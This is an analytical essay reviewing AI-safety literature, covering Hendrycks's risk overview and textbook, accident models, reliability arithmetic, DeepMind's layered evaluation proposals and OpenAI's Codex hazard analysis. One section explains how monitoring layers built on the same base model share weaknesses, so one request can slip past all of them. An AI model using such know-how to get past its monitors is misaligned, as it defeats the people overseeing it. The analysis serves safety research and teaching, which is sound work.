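If the layers all miss the same problems, the probability that a problem gets through is still one in ten. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" lists safety culture as one of the layers, next to red teaming and anomaly detection, but a poor culture is likely to weaken all the others at once, as managers ignore the red team's findings and switch off the noisy anomaly detector. The paper's fictional story illustrates this better than its Swiss cheese model does. A chief risk officer twice warns that safeguards are inadequate, the other executives overrule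 the officer each time, and a non-disparagement agreement keeps the officer's eventual resignation quiet. The company had a risk officer, evaluations and a policy against misuse, but its poor safety culture made all of them ineffective.

Success would be similarly hard to recognize. The authors' ideal laboratory has few notable small-scale failures, which they take as a sign of strong culture. But they also praise high reliability organizations for encouraging staff to report every mistake and near miss. A laboratory that followed this advice would appear to have more failures than one whose staff did not report them.

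### The flipped reward sign

The overview's clearest example of an AI accident happened at OpenAI, as Daniel Ziegler and colleagues reported in 2019. Researchers were training a language model to write helpful and uplifting text when they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward during a code cleanup. The model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text, and it continued overnight without anyone halting it.

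The mathematics explains why the result was so bad. Training of this kind adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected reward $r$ for the text $x$ that it writes. With the sign reversed, the same procedure does the opposite:

$$\max_\theta \operatorname{E}[-r(x)] \quad \text{is the same as} \quad \min_\theta \operatorname{E}[r(x)]$$

The reversed reward trained the model to produce the worst text it could, whereas a broken reward might have produced nonsense. The better the reward distinguished good writing from bad, the more effective this training would be at finding the worst text.

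A root-cause analysis attributes the accident to a programming error. The researchers flipped a sign in the code, which reversed the reward and led to the offensive text. The accident would not have happened without that error, and the remedy is to correct the line. But correcting it offers little protection against the next error, which will probably be in a different line.

An analyst looking for contributing factors would ask why an ordinary mistake went uncorrected all night. No check caught the change before training began, although comparing the rewards for a kind sentence and an abusive one would have exposed it immediately. No automatic monitor read samples of the output and stopped the run, and nobody with the authority to stop it was watching. Training also relied on a single number, so one wrong sign was enough to reverse its objective. Any of the three missing safeguards would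 have limited the damage, and would also have helped with errors nobody has made yet.

This supports the 2022 preference for contributing factors, though it is an easy case because the output was so offensive that any monitor would have noticed it. If the mistake had made the model slightly more flattering, an automatic check might have passed it and a tired researcher might have liked it. The analysis also doesn't rank the missing safeguards, which are easy to think of after an accident. The episode is weak evidence about organizational culture, since the known facts fit both a careless team under a deadline and a careful team that hadn't yet thought of this failure.

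Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe the incident mainly as a critical bug with drastic effects, which is close to the root-cause version. They point to the organization only when they remark that nobody halted the run.

### Accidents without competitors

The authors give competition its own category and want to show that organizations can fail without it. They claim that competitive pressure was low before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant three months later. The space race between the United States and the Soviet Union had largely faded by 1986, and Chernobyl was a state project with no international competitor.

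A few pages later, the overview says that a culture of "maintaining the pace of launches" overtook safety considerations at NASA, citing the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 history, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. It adds in the next sentence that there was no competitive pressure. Both statements can be true, because an agency can be in a hurry without having a rival. But in that case Challenger is an example of schedule pressure, and it doesn't show that an organization under little pressure will have accidents anyway.

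The 2022 list handled this case better because it named productivity pressure and competition pressure separately. Managers can rush because a rival is ahead or because they promised a certain number of launches, and both affect an engineer with doubts in much the same way. The 2023 work made competition a category but left out productivity pressure. This omission matters for AI because a laboratory could escape the race through regulation or a monopoly and still rush because it was missing its own deadlines.

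Chernobyl is harder to judge. The accident happened when a poorly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test on a reactor with design flaws. The plant was state-owned and had no foreign competitor, but neither fact rules out pressure from superiors to complete the test. To learn whether haste contributed, one would have to find out why an unprepared crew was running the test that night.

Another example works against the point. In April 1979 a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The authors describe the facility as free of significant competitive pressure because the state ran it. But it was a military research site during the Cold War, and elsewhere they describe the Cold War as an intense rivalry that drove both sides into dangerous weapons programmes. They also illustrate safety culture with the Manhattan Project,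 a wartime weapons project whose scientists worried until the day of the first test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

The overview treats at least one anecdote with too little caution. It repeats a claim by Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, that the US Air Force had set the codes for its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros before 1977. It leaves out the Air Force's denial, even though the news article it cites is headlined "Air Force Swears: Our Nuke Launch Code Was Never '00000000'".

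None of this refutes the general claim. It would be surprising if accidents happened only to organizations with competitors, and the reward-sign error can be explained without a rival. But the cases were chosen because they were disasters. NASA presumably felt schedule pressure before many launches that succeeded, and without comparing those launches nobody can say how much the pressure raised the risk. A company can still use the cases to decide what to check, but not to estimate how much safer it will be afterwards.

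### A taxonomy by other authors

All three overview authors had worked on the 2022 texts, so a better test of the framing's importance is whether people outside the group reached similar categories. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks, came out in the same month. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of such classifications, lists it under the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a separate research group.

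Critch and Russell organize their taxonomy by accountability, asking whose actions lead to a risk, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. They complain that most research on the largest risks had focused on a single misaligned advanced system, one whose goals differ from those its designers intended, and they argue that this is only one source of danger. Hendrycks makes almost the same complaint in the appendix to his evolution paper, where he criticizes the view that only the AI in the top laboratory's server room matters.

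A reader could arrive at something like three of the overview's four categories by asking who is responsible, without any theory of complex systems. Malicious use is deliberate harm. In a race, the actors are not unified and produce a result that none of them wanted. A laboratory accident is harm that nobody intended. So a list that separates misuse, racing and accidents is poor evidence that its author drew on the 2022 framing.

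The two works were not entirely independent. Critch and Russell gave Berkeley addresses, and Hendrycks had listed UC Berkeley as his affiliation the year before, so they could have discussed these ideas. Both works also appeared when governments had begun to write about AI risk. Critch and Russell explain the term "societal-scale" by annotating a diagram from a draft risk-management framework by NIST, the US standards institute. The similarity could come from personal contact, common reading, or the fact that these are natural distinctions to draw.

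The clearest difference concerns what happens inside an organization. Asking whether an actor meant to cause harm separates accidents from attacks, but it doesn't raise the questions of whether the safety team had enough staff, whether engineers felt able to object, or whether managers had tired of false alarms. The overview has a whole chapter on these matters because it draws on the work of safety engineers. A later text that discusses them is more likely to have drawn on the 2022 framing, or on the same engineers, than one that only warns about races and accidents.

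## Complex systems and safety engineering in the 2024 textbook

The 2023 overview left out the risk equation, the logarithmic measure of reliability and the case against root causes. Hendrycks restored all three in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which turned the earlier material into a textbook for undergraduates and postgraduates. Its first chapter has the same title and the same four categories of risk as the 2023 overview. The book's introduction loosely matches each category to a later chapter, pairing organizational risks with the chapter on safety engineering. Complex systems have their own chapter.

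Hendrycks also revised some of the 2022 theory. He changed the name of the research area that makes AI systems less hazardous from "alignment" to "control," and he advises against the phrase "solving the alignment problem" because it suggests that risk can fall to zero. The book has no section on the X-Risk Sheet, the 2022 form for applying the framing to a research paper.

### Accident models

An accident model is a theory of how accidents happen, and it affects what engineers look for when they check a system. Hendrycks begins with models that trace an accident to a failed component. These include the Swiss cheese model, which he had already used in 2023, and the bow tie diagram, which puts a possible accident in the middle, measures to prevent it on the left and measures to limit the harm on the right. The Titanic, for example, had watertight compartments to prevent sinking but too few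 lifeboats to limit the deaths. Fault tree analysis works backward from an accident to its possible causes and shows whether one cause is enough or several are needed together. Either a mechanical or an electrical failure can stop a pump, but a fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat. For AI he prefers a more flexible decision tree. Its questions are much like those in Critch and Russell's taxonomy, such as whether any unified group is accountable for creating the system.

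He then warns students that safety engineers largely consider these models outdated, because the models represent each event as directly causing the next. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although every part worked as designed, so checking the parts one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could switch off the descent thrusters. When the legs unfolded before landing, the movement set off the sensors, and the software cut the thrusters too early.

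Feedback causes a different difficulty. Suppose a program ranks advertisements by their clicks, but people click more on whatever is at the top. If it corrects too little for position, an irrelevant advertisement can stay at the top because it is already there. If it corrects too much, whichever advertisement is on top seems to underperform, and the order keeps changing. An engineer could still call the wrong estimate of position's effect the root cause, so the example is better evidence of feedback loops than of accidents without a root cause.

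The textbook's most persuasive example is a crowded venue where guests keep spilling drinks. Hiring a bigger room would prevent more spills than asking the guests who spilled drinks last time to be careful. Crowding makes every spill more likely without causing any particular one. The 2022 posts made the same point about smoking and cancer.

The 2022 paper cited Perrow alongside researchers who study high reliability organizations. In the textbook, Hendrycks presents them as rivals and calls their debate unsettled. Some high reliability organizations have had several near misses, which could mean that their safeguards worked or that they were lucky.

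According to this theory, high reliability organizations study mistakes and near misses, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, practise for surprises and let anyone raise an alarm. Critics object that the organizations in the original studies understood their technology almost completely and had hardly changed their processes for decades. Safety was also part of their business, since an airline with frequent crashes would lose passengers. AI companies, by contrast, cannot fully explain their systems and replace them often, and their customers may never notice a neglected safety check. The five habits are probably still worth having, but the record of air traffic control is weak evidence that they would be enough at an AI company.

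The remaining models treat safety as keeping a whole system within limits. Rasmussen's has six levels, from government down to the work itself. In Leveson's, each level places constraints on the one below, and those constraints can weaken over time. If staff skip a check and nothing happens, they may conclude the check was unnecessary. Dekker's model focuses on this drift, in which many small, seemingly harmless changes add up to a risk nobody chose to take.

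None of this depended on the 2022 framing. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) compared system safety with reliability engineering almost two decades earlier. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* is on the textbook's reading list and in the bibliography that Hendrycks and Mazeika compiled in 2022.

### Safe design principles

Two of the textbook's eight design principles, least privilege and transparency, were on the 2022 list but not the 2023 one. Transparency means operators know enough about a system to use it safely, as a pilot must know how to override the autopilot. Least privilege means giving an AI system no more access than its task requires, which might rule out an internet connection. Separation of duties would divide a job among several specialized systems so that none could misuse the whole. A fail-safe keeps a system safe when it breaks. In a lift,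 for example, the tension in the cable holds the brakes open, so they clamp shut if the cable snaps. Hendrycks suggests that an AI system could similarly stop acting when its confidence in its decisions falls too low.

For redundancy, he proposes a "moral parliament" inside an AI system, where simulated representatives of different ethical theories negotiate and vote. Negative feedback could come from a monitor that disconnects a system from the internet if the system becomes too powerful. The other two principles are defence in depth and antifragility, the capacity to become stronger after setbacks, as an immune system does after an infection.

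Antifragility conflicts with some of the other principles. A system that keeps learning after release can correct its mistakes, but it can also learn unwanted behavior. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and took it offline after 16 hours because it was posting racist and sexist remarks. Hendrycks acknowledges the conflict and advises designers to think carefully before using adaptive systems. Because the eight principles can conflict, they are more useful as questions to ask about a design than as a checklist.

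### Nines of reliability

Reliability is the probability $p$ that a system works correctly on a given occasion. Because small differences near 100 per cent matter a great deal, engineers count the nines:

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

A system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has $1-p = 0.001$, so $k = 3$. On average, it makes its first mistake at decision $1/(1-p)$, or 1,000. Raising reliability from 50 to 75 per cent doubles the average wait, from two decisions to four. Raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the wait ten times as long.

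An average wait of 1,000 decisions doesn't mean that the first 999 are safe. The chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 decisions is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A system with three nines of reliability (99.9%) would make about a thousand mistakes a day if it made a million decisions a day. A developer therefore has to know how often people will use a system before deciding how many nines it needs.

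Hendrycks suggests a goal of less than a 0.01 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per century, which is four nines (99.99 per cent) of reliability. If the chance stayed constant at 0.01 per cent, the average wait for a catastrophe would be 10,000 centuries, or a million years. This target is easier to work with than the extended risk equation, which he also keeps. But nobody could confirm by observation that it had been met, so the figure depends entirely on a model of what might go wrong.

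The measure also omits severity. A game-playing program and a self-driving car may both have three nines, but only the car's mistakes can kill people. Hendrycks illustrates the problem with a set of mostly small events whose average impact is about 4. Adding one event with an impact of 10,000 raises the average to about 14 but leaves the median at about 3. A laboratory could have a long record of minor incidents and learn almost nothing from it about the rare event that matters most.

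### When layers share a weakness

Hendrycks proposes counting each layer of defence as roughly one more nine of reliability, assuming each removes about 90 per cent of the remaining risk. In his three-layer example, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, give it an "artificial conscience" that steers it away from reducing human wellbeing, and set other AI systems to watch for misbehaviour.

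The nines add up in this way when the layers fail independently. Suppose each of three layers stops 99 per cent of failures. The share that gets through all of them is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

That is one in a million, or six nines. Now suppose that one failure in a thousand exploits a weakness that all three layers share and so defeats them together, while the rest meet independent layers as before:

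$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.001$$

About one in a thousand gets through, instead of one in a million. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference, but halving the shared weakness would halve the risk.

Testing the layers separately would hardly reveal the problem. Each would stop about 98.9 per cent of failures instead of 99, a difference easily put down to chance, but the combined system would be a thousand times less safe than multiplying the layers' failure rates suggests. To find the shared weakness, testers have to attack all the layers together and see whether they fail together.

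Such weaknesses are likely in AI. If a company builds both its model and the watchdog from the same base model, an unusual request that gets past one may well get past the other. The assumption that each layer removes 90 per cent of the *remaining* risk is also demanding, because the failures that reach the second layer have already got past the first and may be harder than average to stop. Hendrycks's other example is better in this respect because its four defences work in different ways, although a manager in a hurry could still cut them all short. To guard against unexpected abilities, a company would increase computing power about threefold with each new training run instead of tenfold, screen for dangerous capabilities, release the model in stages and monitor it afterwards.

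Perrow's normal accident theory raises a further objection, that redundancy itself adds complexity. Extra components can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and operators who get contradictory instructions from several monitors may not know which to believe. Some invented numbers show how this could matter. Suppose $n$ independent layers each miss 1 per cent of failures, but every pair of layers also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident by interacting. The total risk is approximately

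$$0.01^n + \frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times 0.00001$$

Two layers give a risk of about 11 in 100,000, and three reduce it to about 3 in 100,000. A fourth raises it to 6, because it adds three new pairs of layers that can interfere with each other and the first three leave it almost nothing to catch. The best number of layers depends on how often they interfere, which designers seldom know in advance. Hendrycks reports Perrow's objection fairly and recommends avoiding too much complexity, but he doesn't incorporate the objection into the rule that a layer adds a nine of reliability.

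### The hallmarks of complexity

The chapter on complex systems starts with two kinds of system that people can understand through their parts. An observer can trace how a bicycle works from pedal to wheel. A gas has too many molecules to trace, but they are independent enough for averages to describe it. Neither approach works for an ant colony. A hundred army ants on the ground walk in circles until they die, while tens of thousands find food and build bridges with their bodies.

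Hendrycks lists seven hallmarks of complex systems and looks for them in deep learning, in the organizations that develop AI and in politics.

| Hallmark | Deep learning | Organizations and politics |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Larger language models gain abilities such as three-digit arithmetic | A company's culture does not exist in any one employee |
| Feedback and nonlinearity | An agent that plays against itself faces a better opponent as it improves | Projects with early funding get results and attract more funding |
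| Self-organization | No plan assigns tasks to parts of the network before training | Researchers choose their own questions |
| Self-organized criticality | Some abilities appear abruptly | Breakthroughs interrupt long periods of small advances |
| Distributed functionality | A feature activates many neurons, and a neuron may respond to many features | Work continues when people leave |
| Scalable structure | Error falls with size according to a power law | Governments and campaigns have local and national levels |
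| Adaptive behaviour | A few examples in a prompt are enough for a model to do a new task | Companies adjust to new regulations and customers |

The match with deep learning is the better supported of the two, because some of it rests on measurement. When researchers at DeepMind trained language models of different sizes, they fitted the loss $L$, a measure of prediction error, with the equation

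$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the model, $D$ is the amount of training data, and $E$ is the lowest loss that any model could reach. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Developers can use the equation to estimate a model's loss before they train it, but not to predict which new abilities will come with a lower loss.

The evidence for criticality is weaker. In one experiment, a network's accuracy stayed near zero for 100,000 training steps and was close to 100 per cent by one million. Self-organized criticality means that a system keeps itself near a tipping point, and a single abrupt jump during training doesn't show that.

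Hendrycks relies on illustrations to show that organizations are complex systems. "Scalable structure" refers to a mathematical law in the first column and to the existence of several tiers in the second, and his worked example of companies and research institutes omits it. Few people would deny that a company is a complex system, but the hallmarks cannot show that AI companies are especially prone to accidents, because a bakery chain also has a culture, adapts to its customers and survives the departure of staff. The argument that AI companies are especially accident-prone has to rest on the hazards they handle and the pressures they are under.

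Hendrycks concedes an important point that was missing from the 2022 posts, which is that complexity is a matter of degree and depends partly on what people understand. Physicists once thought of superconductivity as complex, but it became much simpler once they treated pairs of electrons, rather than single electrons, as the basic unit. Neural networks might become simpler in the same way if researchers found the right units. This partly answers the reader who defended reductionism in 2022. Hendrycks objects in the textbook that taking networks apart has produced few successes for a great deal of effort, and a few good discoveries could change that record.

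### AI safety as a wicked problem

Hendrycks draws five lessons for AI safety from the study of complex systems. Nobody can predict every failure from theory, so developers have to experiment. A system may pursue a subgoal at the expense of its original goal. A safe system may become unsafe when developers scale it up. The best way to build a large system is still to start with a small one that works. Human supervision cannot guarantee safety, because people make mistakes and AI systems will probably act too fast for anyone to approve each decision.

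Much of this comes from the 2022 posts, including the example of a department that captures power inside a company. Gall's *The Systems Bible* is on the chapter's reading list and in the 2022 paper's bibliography. The posts called the theory predictive, but the textbook more modestly calls it "a useful vocabulary".

Hendrycks then distinguishes puzzles, ordinary problems and wicked problems. A puzzle such as a sudoku has one right answer and supplies all the information needed to find it. An ordinary problem, such as a fault in a car, takes investigation, but the mechanic knows when the car is working again. Each wicked problem is unique and has no single explanation or perfect solution. Attempts to solve it can do harm, and it may never be clear whether the work is finished. He concludes that AI safety is a wicked problem that will take continuing effort.

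His examples of interventions that backfired are the best part of this argument. In 1989 Mexico City tried to reduce pollution by barring each car from the roads on certain days. Some residents bought a second car, often an old and dirty one, so they could drive every day, and emissions eventually rose above their original level. In Northern Ireland, a subsidy for renewable heating paid slightly more than the price of wood pellets, so businesses made money by heating empty buildings. The Netherlands had more success by building cycle routes that made driving less attractive.

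Hendrycks explains such cases by saying that a complex system tends to return to a stable state, and that changing the conditions is better than pushing against them. He admits that these explanations are largely speculative, but they give him a reason to prefer reducing competition between AI developers, or improving their research culture, to fixing faulty products one at a time. If a rule left the pressure to launch early in place, developers might well find a way around it, as drivers did by buying a second car.

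The wicked-problem label is less helpful for deciding when to stop. Hendrycks's list of successes includes smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980 after an intensive campaign that began in 1967. If smallpox was a wicked problem, then some wicked problems have a definite end. AI safety also contains many ordinary problems, such as the reversed reward sign at OpenAI, which had a clear correction. The label fits the field as a whole, but it doesn't justify leaving any particular fault unfixed.

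The advice to learn by trial and error conflicts with the safety engineering chapter's warning that developers need evidence of safety before risking disaster, just as a person needs no proof that a gun is loaded to refuse Russian roulette. Developers can follow both only if they can limit their experiments to systems whose failures are recoverable. Starting small and scaling up carefully is meant to ensure this, but a system that is safe when small may not stay safe when scaled up, which limits what developers can learn from small systems. Hendrycks accepts this limit and calls gradual scaling probably the best option rather than a guarantee. The textbook therefore only partly answers the objection, raised by readers of the 2022 posts, that a final catastrophe allows no second attempt.

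### Readers and students

The book is free to read under an open-access licence, and its website has videos, slides, quizzes and discussion questions for teachers. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger and Boaz Barak recommend it in the opening pages. Barak, of Harvard, calls it the most comprehensive case that AI poses catastrophic risks, and worth reading "even if you disagree with some of Hendrycks' arguments". These endorsements show that established researchers outside Hendrycks's organization thought the book worth students' time, though endorsements printed in a book are not independent reviews.

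By September 2024, *A+AI* (2024), a paper on AI's threats to society and their governance, had already cited both the textbook and the 2023 overview. These citations are evidence only of familiarity with the two works, not of their influence on the paper.

The textbook also took ideas and documents from AI companies. On the book's website, Hendrycks adds Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* to the safety engineering reading list, alongside Leveson and Perrow. The printed list doesn't include it. The course could therefore resemble a company's safety policy because it taught that policy.

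Enrolments, syllabuses and completion rates would show how many people had met the framing, but people who choose a course on AI safety probably already cared about the subject. To find out whether the course changed their work, a researcher could compare safety tests designed by graduates with those designed by similar applicants who did not get a place. If graduates more often tested several defences together, or asked who had the authority to stop a run, that would be good evidence that the course had changed their work.

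## Sociotechnical evaluation proposals from AI laboratories

A laboratory that accepts the complex-systems view has to decide what to measure besides the model. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes three layers of evaluation for systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Capability evaluations test a model or its components in isolation from users and society. Human-interaction evaluations study what happens when people use the system. Systemic-impact evaluations study its effects on institutions, the economy, society and the natural environment.

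### Why tests of the model are not enough

Weidinger and colleagues adopt Leveson's principle that checking parts one at a time cannot establish the safety of a whole system. They argue that harm from generative AI can come from a combination of model, user and institution, so whether a capability causes harm depends on the context.

They add that a capability score is only a proxy, because the harm happens to people who were not in the test. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose chatbot A gives false answers 2 per cent of the time, in confident prose, and users believe 60 per cent of them. Chatbot B is wrong 5 per cent of the time but shows its sources, and users believe only 10 per cent of its false answers. The chance that an answer misleads someone is

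$$A: 0.02 \times 0.60 = 0.012 \qquad B: 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

Chatbot A misleads more than twice as many people, although it does better on a test of accuracy.

The argument is weaker for abilities that a few people could use to cause a catastrophe. If one user in a million wants help with a weapon, and 100 million people have access to a model, the developer should expect about 100 such users. The main question is then whether the model can give useful help, because the other layers hardly matter if it cannot.

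Studying users is useful even when assessing the risk from dangerous biological information, because a correct recipe may be useless to someone with no laboratory skills. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing whether the model produces such information, how hard it is for people to use, and how a resulting hazard might spread.

### Methods at each layer

| Layer | What evaluators examine | Main methods |
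|---|---|---|
| Capability | Training data, filters, energy use and, most often, model outputs | Human annotation, benchmarks, adversarial testing |
| Human interaction | How people use a system and how it affects them | Behavioural experiments, user research, passive monitoring |
| Systemic impact | Institutions, labour markets, public information, ecosystems | Pilots and staged releases, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations |

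At the capability layer, human annotators judge outputs against written criteria, such as whether an image is violent. These annotators are seldom representative of the general population, and merging their labels into one verdict hides disagreements on sensitive topics. Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with known right answers, need few enough resources to run throughout training, but they can measure the wrong thing. For example, one test of harmful stereotyping included the association between "Norwegian" and "salmon". Adversarial testing, or red teaming, can find problems that nobody had listed, but the public usually discovers new ones after release.

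Human-interaction methods trade realism against control. Behavioural experiments let researchers isolate a cause, but in an artificial setting. User research examines a particular product, and its findings may not apply to others. Passive monitoring records how people use a released system, but rarely shows cause and effect.

Small effects are especially hard to catch in an experiment. Suppose exposure to a chatbot raises the share of people who hold some false belief from 10 to 11 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need roughly this many people in each group:

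$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.11 \times 0.89)}{(0.11 - 0.10)^2} \approx 14{,}700$$

Few laboratories run experiments of that size. Among 100 million users, however, the same rise would mean a million more people with the false belief.

To evaluate systemic impact, researchers can observe and interview staff at a hospital or business that is piloting a system. Such fieldwork has shown how an older, non-generative AI system worsened discrimination in a police force. Impact assessments track wider indicators such as employment. Forecasters compare what AI can do with the tasks that make up a job, although they can't tell from an overlap whether the worker will become more productive or unemployed.

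The layers also affect one another. Annotators' opinions and backgrounds influence how developers adapt a model, so society affects capability as well as the reverse. Worse performance for some groups of users may be an early sign of unequal effects across society. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want evaluators to work on all three layers at once, before and after release. But they sort their methods by layer, and a company that gave each layer to a separate team could easily miss a feedback loop that runs through all three.

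### Misinformation at each layer

The paper's main case study is misinformation. In May 2023, an AI-generated image on Twitter led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon that never happened, and the US stock market briefly fell. The image's realism, the people who believed it and the newsrooms that repeated it all contributed.

**Capability.** Evaluators can check a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database, or ask whether a source supports them. The TruthfulQA benchmark measures how often a model repeats falsehoods it learned by imitating human writing. These checks work badly where the facts are disputed or changing. Falsehood alone is also a poor guide to harm, because some false outputs, such as a video of a cat scuba diving, will not be believed. Weidinger and colleagues therefore propose also measuring how realistic an output looks and how much it matters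 politically, for example just before an election. They admit that common automatic scores for realism agree poorly with human judgement.

A developer could use these results to learn that a model invents medical facts more often than legal ones, or that a new version is more accurate than the last, but not to estimate how many people the model would mislead.

To evaluate human interaction, researchers can show people real and synthetic content and ask them to tell the two apart, or measure their beliefs before and after exposure. Several studies found that AI-generated misinformation deceives people more easily than human-made misinformation. Others found that repetition and emotional appeals make falsehoods more persuasive. Evaluators should also test whether people start to reject true evidence as fake.

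This layer can change a decision about product design. Labels on synthetic content can make people more inclined to believe whatever has no label, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Suppose people believe 40 per cent of fakes when there are no labels. With labels, they believe 10 per cent of the fakes that carry one and 50 per cent of those that slip through. If the labels catch a share $x$ of fakes, people believe

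$$0.10x + 0.50(1 - x) = 0.50 - 0.40x$$

On these invented figures, labels do more harm than good unless they catch more than a quarter of all fakes. A developer could measure the catch rate with a technical test, but would need an experiment with people to find the threshold.

**Systemic impact.** Evaluators can follow public trust in the media over time, or estimate how much false synthetic content reaches people. An earlier study estimated how much fake news reached Americans, using representative samples of their mobile, desktop and television use. Weidinger and colleagues also include tests of watermarks and detectors in this layer, which is odd because a laboratory can test a watermark without studying society. A developer could use this layer to find that public information had got worse as people adopted AI, and the first two layers to help judge whether its own product was a plausible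 contributor.

The case is a plan assembled from other researchers' studies. Nobody in it evaluates a single system at all three layers, so it shows that methods exist for each layer but not that a developer can combine them to reach an overall judgment.

### Who should evaluate, and what they will miss

Weidinger and colleagues give the main responsibility for capability tests to model developers, who know most about what they are building. In their view, companies that turn models into products are best placed to study users, while governments, civic groups and other outside organizations are often best placed to study systemic impact. These roles overlap, and one company may both build and deploy a model. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a shorter summary for the public, also gives designated public authorities a part in studying applications.

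This arrangement makes sense given each group's expertise, but the companies hold the usage data that governments would need for systemic studies. The paper partly recognizes this when it says that application developers could use their own data for such studies. The arrangement also lets a laboratory complete its own share and treat the least developed kind of evaluation as someone else's responsibility.

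The DeepMind researchers acknowledge several limits of evaluation. A general-purpose system has no fixed set of users or uses, so evaluators have to imagine some and start with the most dangerous. They cannot test for failures that nobody has anticipated. Some harms, such as the effect of social media on teenage eating disorders, are difficult to trace even after they occur. Testing can also be objectionable, as when measuring a system's performance for a minority group would require collecting sensitive information about its members. For these reasons, the researchers want companies to monitor systems after release, give people a way to report harm, and be ready to suspend a system.

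Weidinger and colleagues also say that evaluation is never value-neutral, because someone has to choose which harms to test for, how to measure them and what score is good enough. A test that measures bias only by how a model links gender with occupations leaves out religion, disability and much else. False statements matter more in a news service than in a tool for writing fiction, so a score that is acceptable for the fiction tool can be unacceptable for the news service. Weidinger and colleagues recommend documenting such choices and leaving the important ones to legitimate public processes. These choices don't make the results arbitrary, since people could disagree about how many misleading answers to tolerate and still agree that one chatbot gives more of them than another.

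The three layers of the DeepMind framework cover the model, its users and society, but not the laboratory that develops the model. The 2022 framing included a developer's safety culture, deadlines and safety budget in the system under analysis. Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluators need enough staff and computing power, independence from the developers, and results in time to influence decisions. But they treat these as conditions for good evaluation and leave the examination of a company's governance to wider safety audits.

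### OpenAI's hazard analysis for Codex

OpenAI had borrowed more directly from safety engineering the year before. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) assessed Codex, a language model that writes computer code. A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm and the conditions that would lead to it.

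Engineers normally start a hazard analysis knowing roughly what their system can do. Nobody knew this about Codex, so Khlaaf and colleagues tested its abilities first. Codex handled two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It failed at code in which several processes run at once, and a single word in the request often determined whether the answer was right.

They then looked for hazards in six areas, including the model's applications, its alignment with what users want, product design, and economic and environmental effects. They defined four kinds of loss: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors with serious consequences. They rated each hazard's severity and estimated its probability, and used both to determine what the company should do.

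| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Review |
| Critical | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review |
| Major | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review | Review |
| Minor | Review | Review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

"Stop" means halting operations until someone fixes the problem. "Senior decision" means upper management accepts or rejects the risk. "Review" means the risk is acceptable once managers have reviewed it.

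Khlaaf and colleagues initially rated the hazards in two of their three worked examples critical and probable, which placed both in the "stop" region. Codex could write code that discriminated against some groups, and it tended to add more bugs when a programmer's code already had some. They expected controls such as usage policies, blocked outputs and security tools to reduce the probability to occasional, which would still leave the decision to senior managers.

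In the remaining example, a hostile state or group could use Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could manage only small, tightly specified tasks. The rating therefore depended on a weakness of the model. If the probability rose one step, to remote, senior managers would have to decide whether to accept the risk, and if it rose another step, the company would have to stop. Khlaaf and colleagues called for continuous evaluation for this reason. By 2026 people were using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to build whole apps and websites, so the rating could not simply carry over to newer models.

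This method comes much closer to a decision than DeepMind's layers, because every combination of ratings leads to an action. It is less suited to systemic effects. Khlaaf and colleagues list job losses and rising inequality as hazards, but their severity definitions mention neither. They were also among the few to consider how a product might affect its users' attention, and they warned that programmers who trusted Codex too much would miss safety problems, or fall "asleep at the wheel".

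### What DeepMind applied to Gemini

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, April 2024) describes how DeepMind staff evaluated Gemini, the company's main family of models. The paper repeats the case for studying users and society, but the work it reports was mostly capability evaluation. The staff relied primarily on fixed benchmarks with automatic grading, used classifiers to look for violations of the company's safety policies, and had people attack the model in conversation, adapting their attacks to its replies.

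The report says that DeepMind was extending its methods to studies of people, and it cites experiments at several leading laboratories as proof that such studies are feasible. For Gemini Ultra, however, the evaluators concentrated on early indicators of harm, such as the model's outputs. They explained their priorities by citing the 2023 framework, which had proposed sharing the work among different organizations, so the framework was part of DeepMind's reason for doing less of the systemic work itself.

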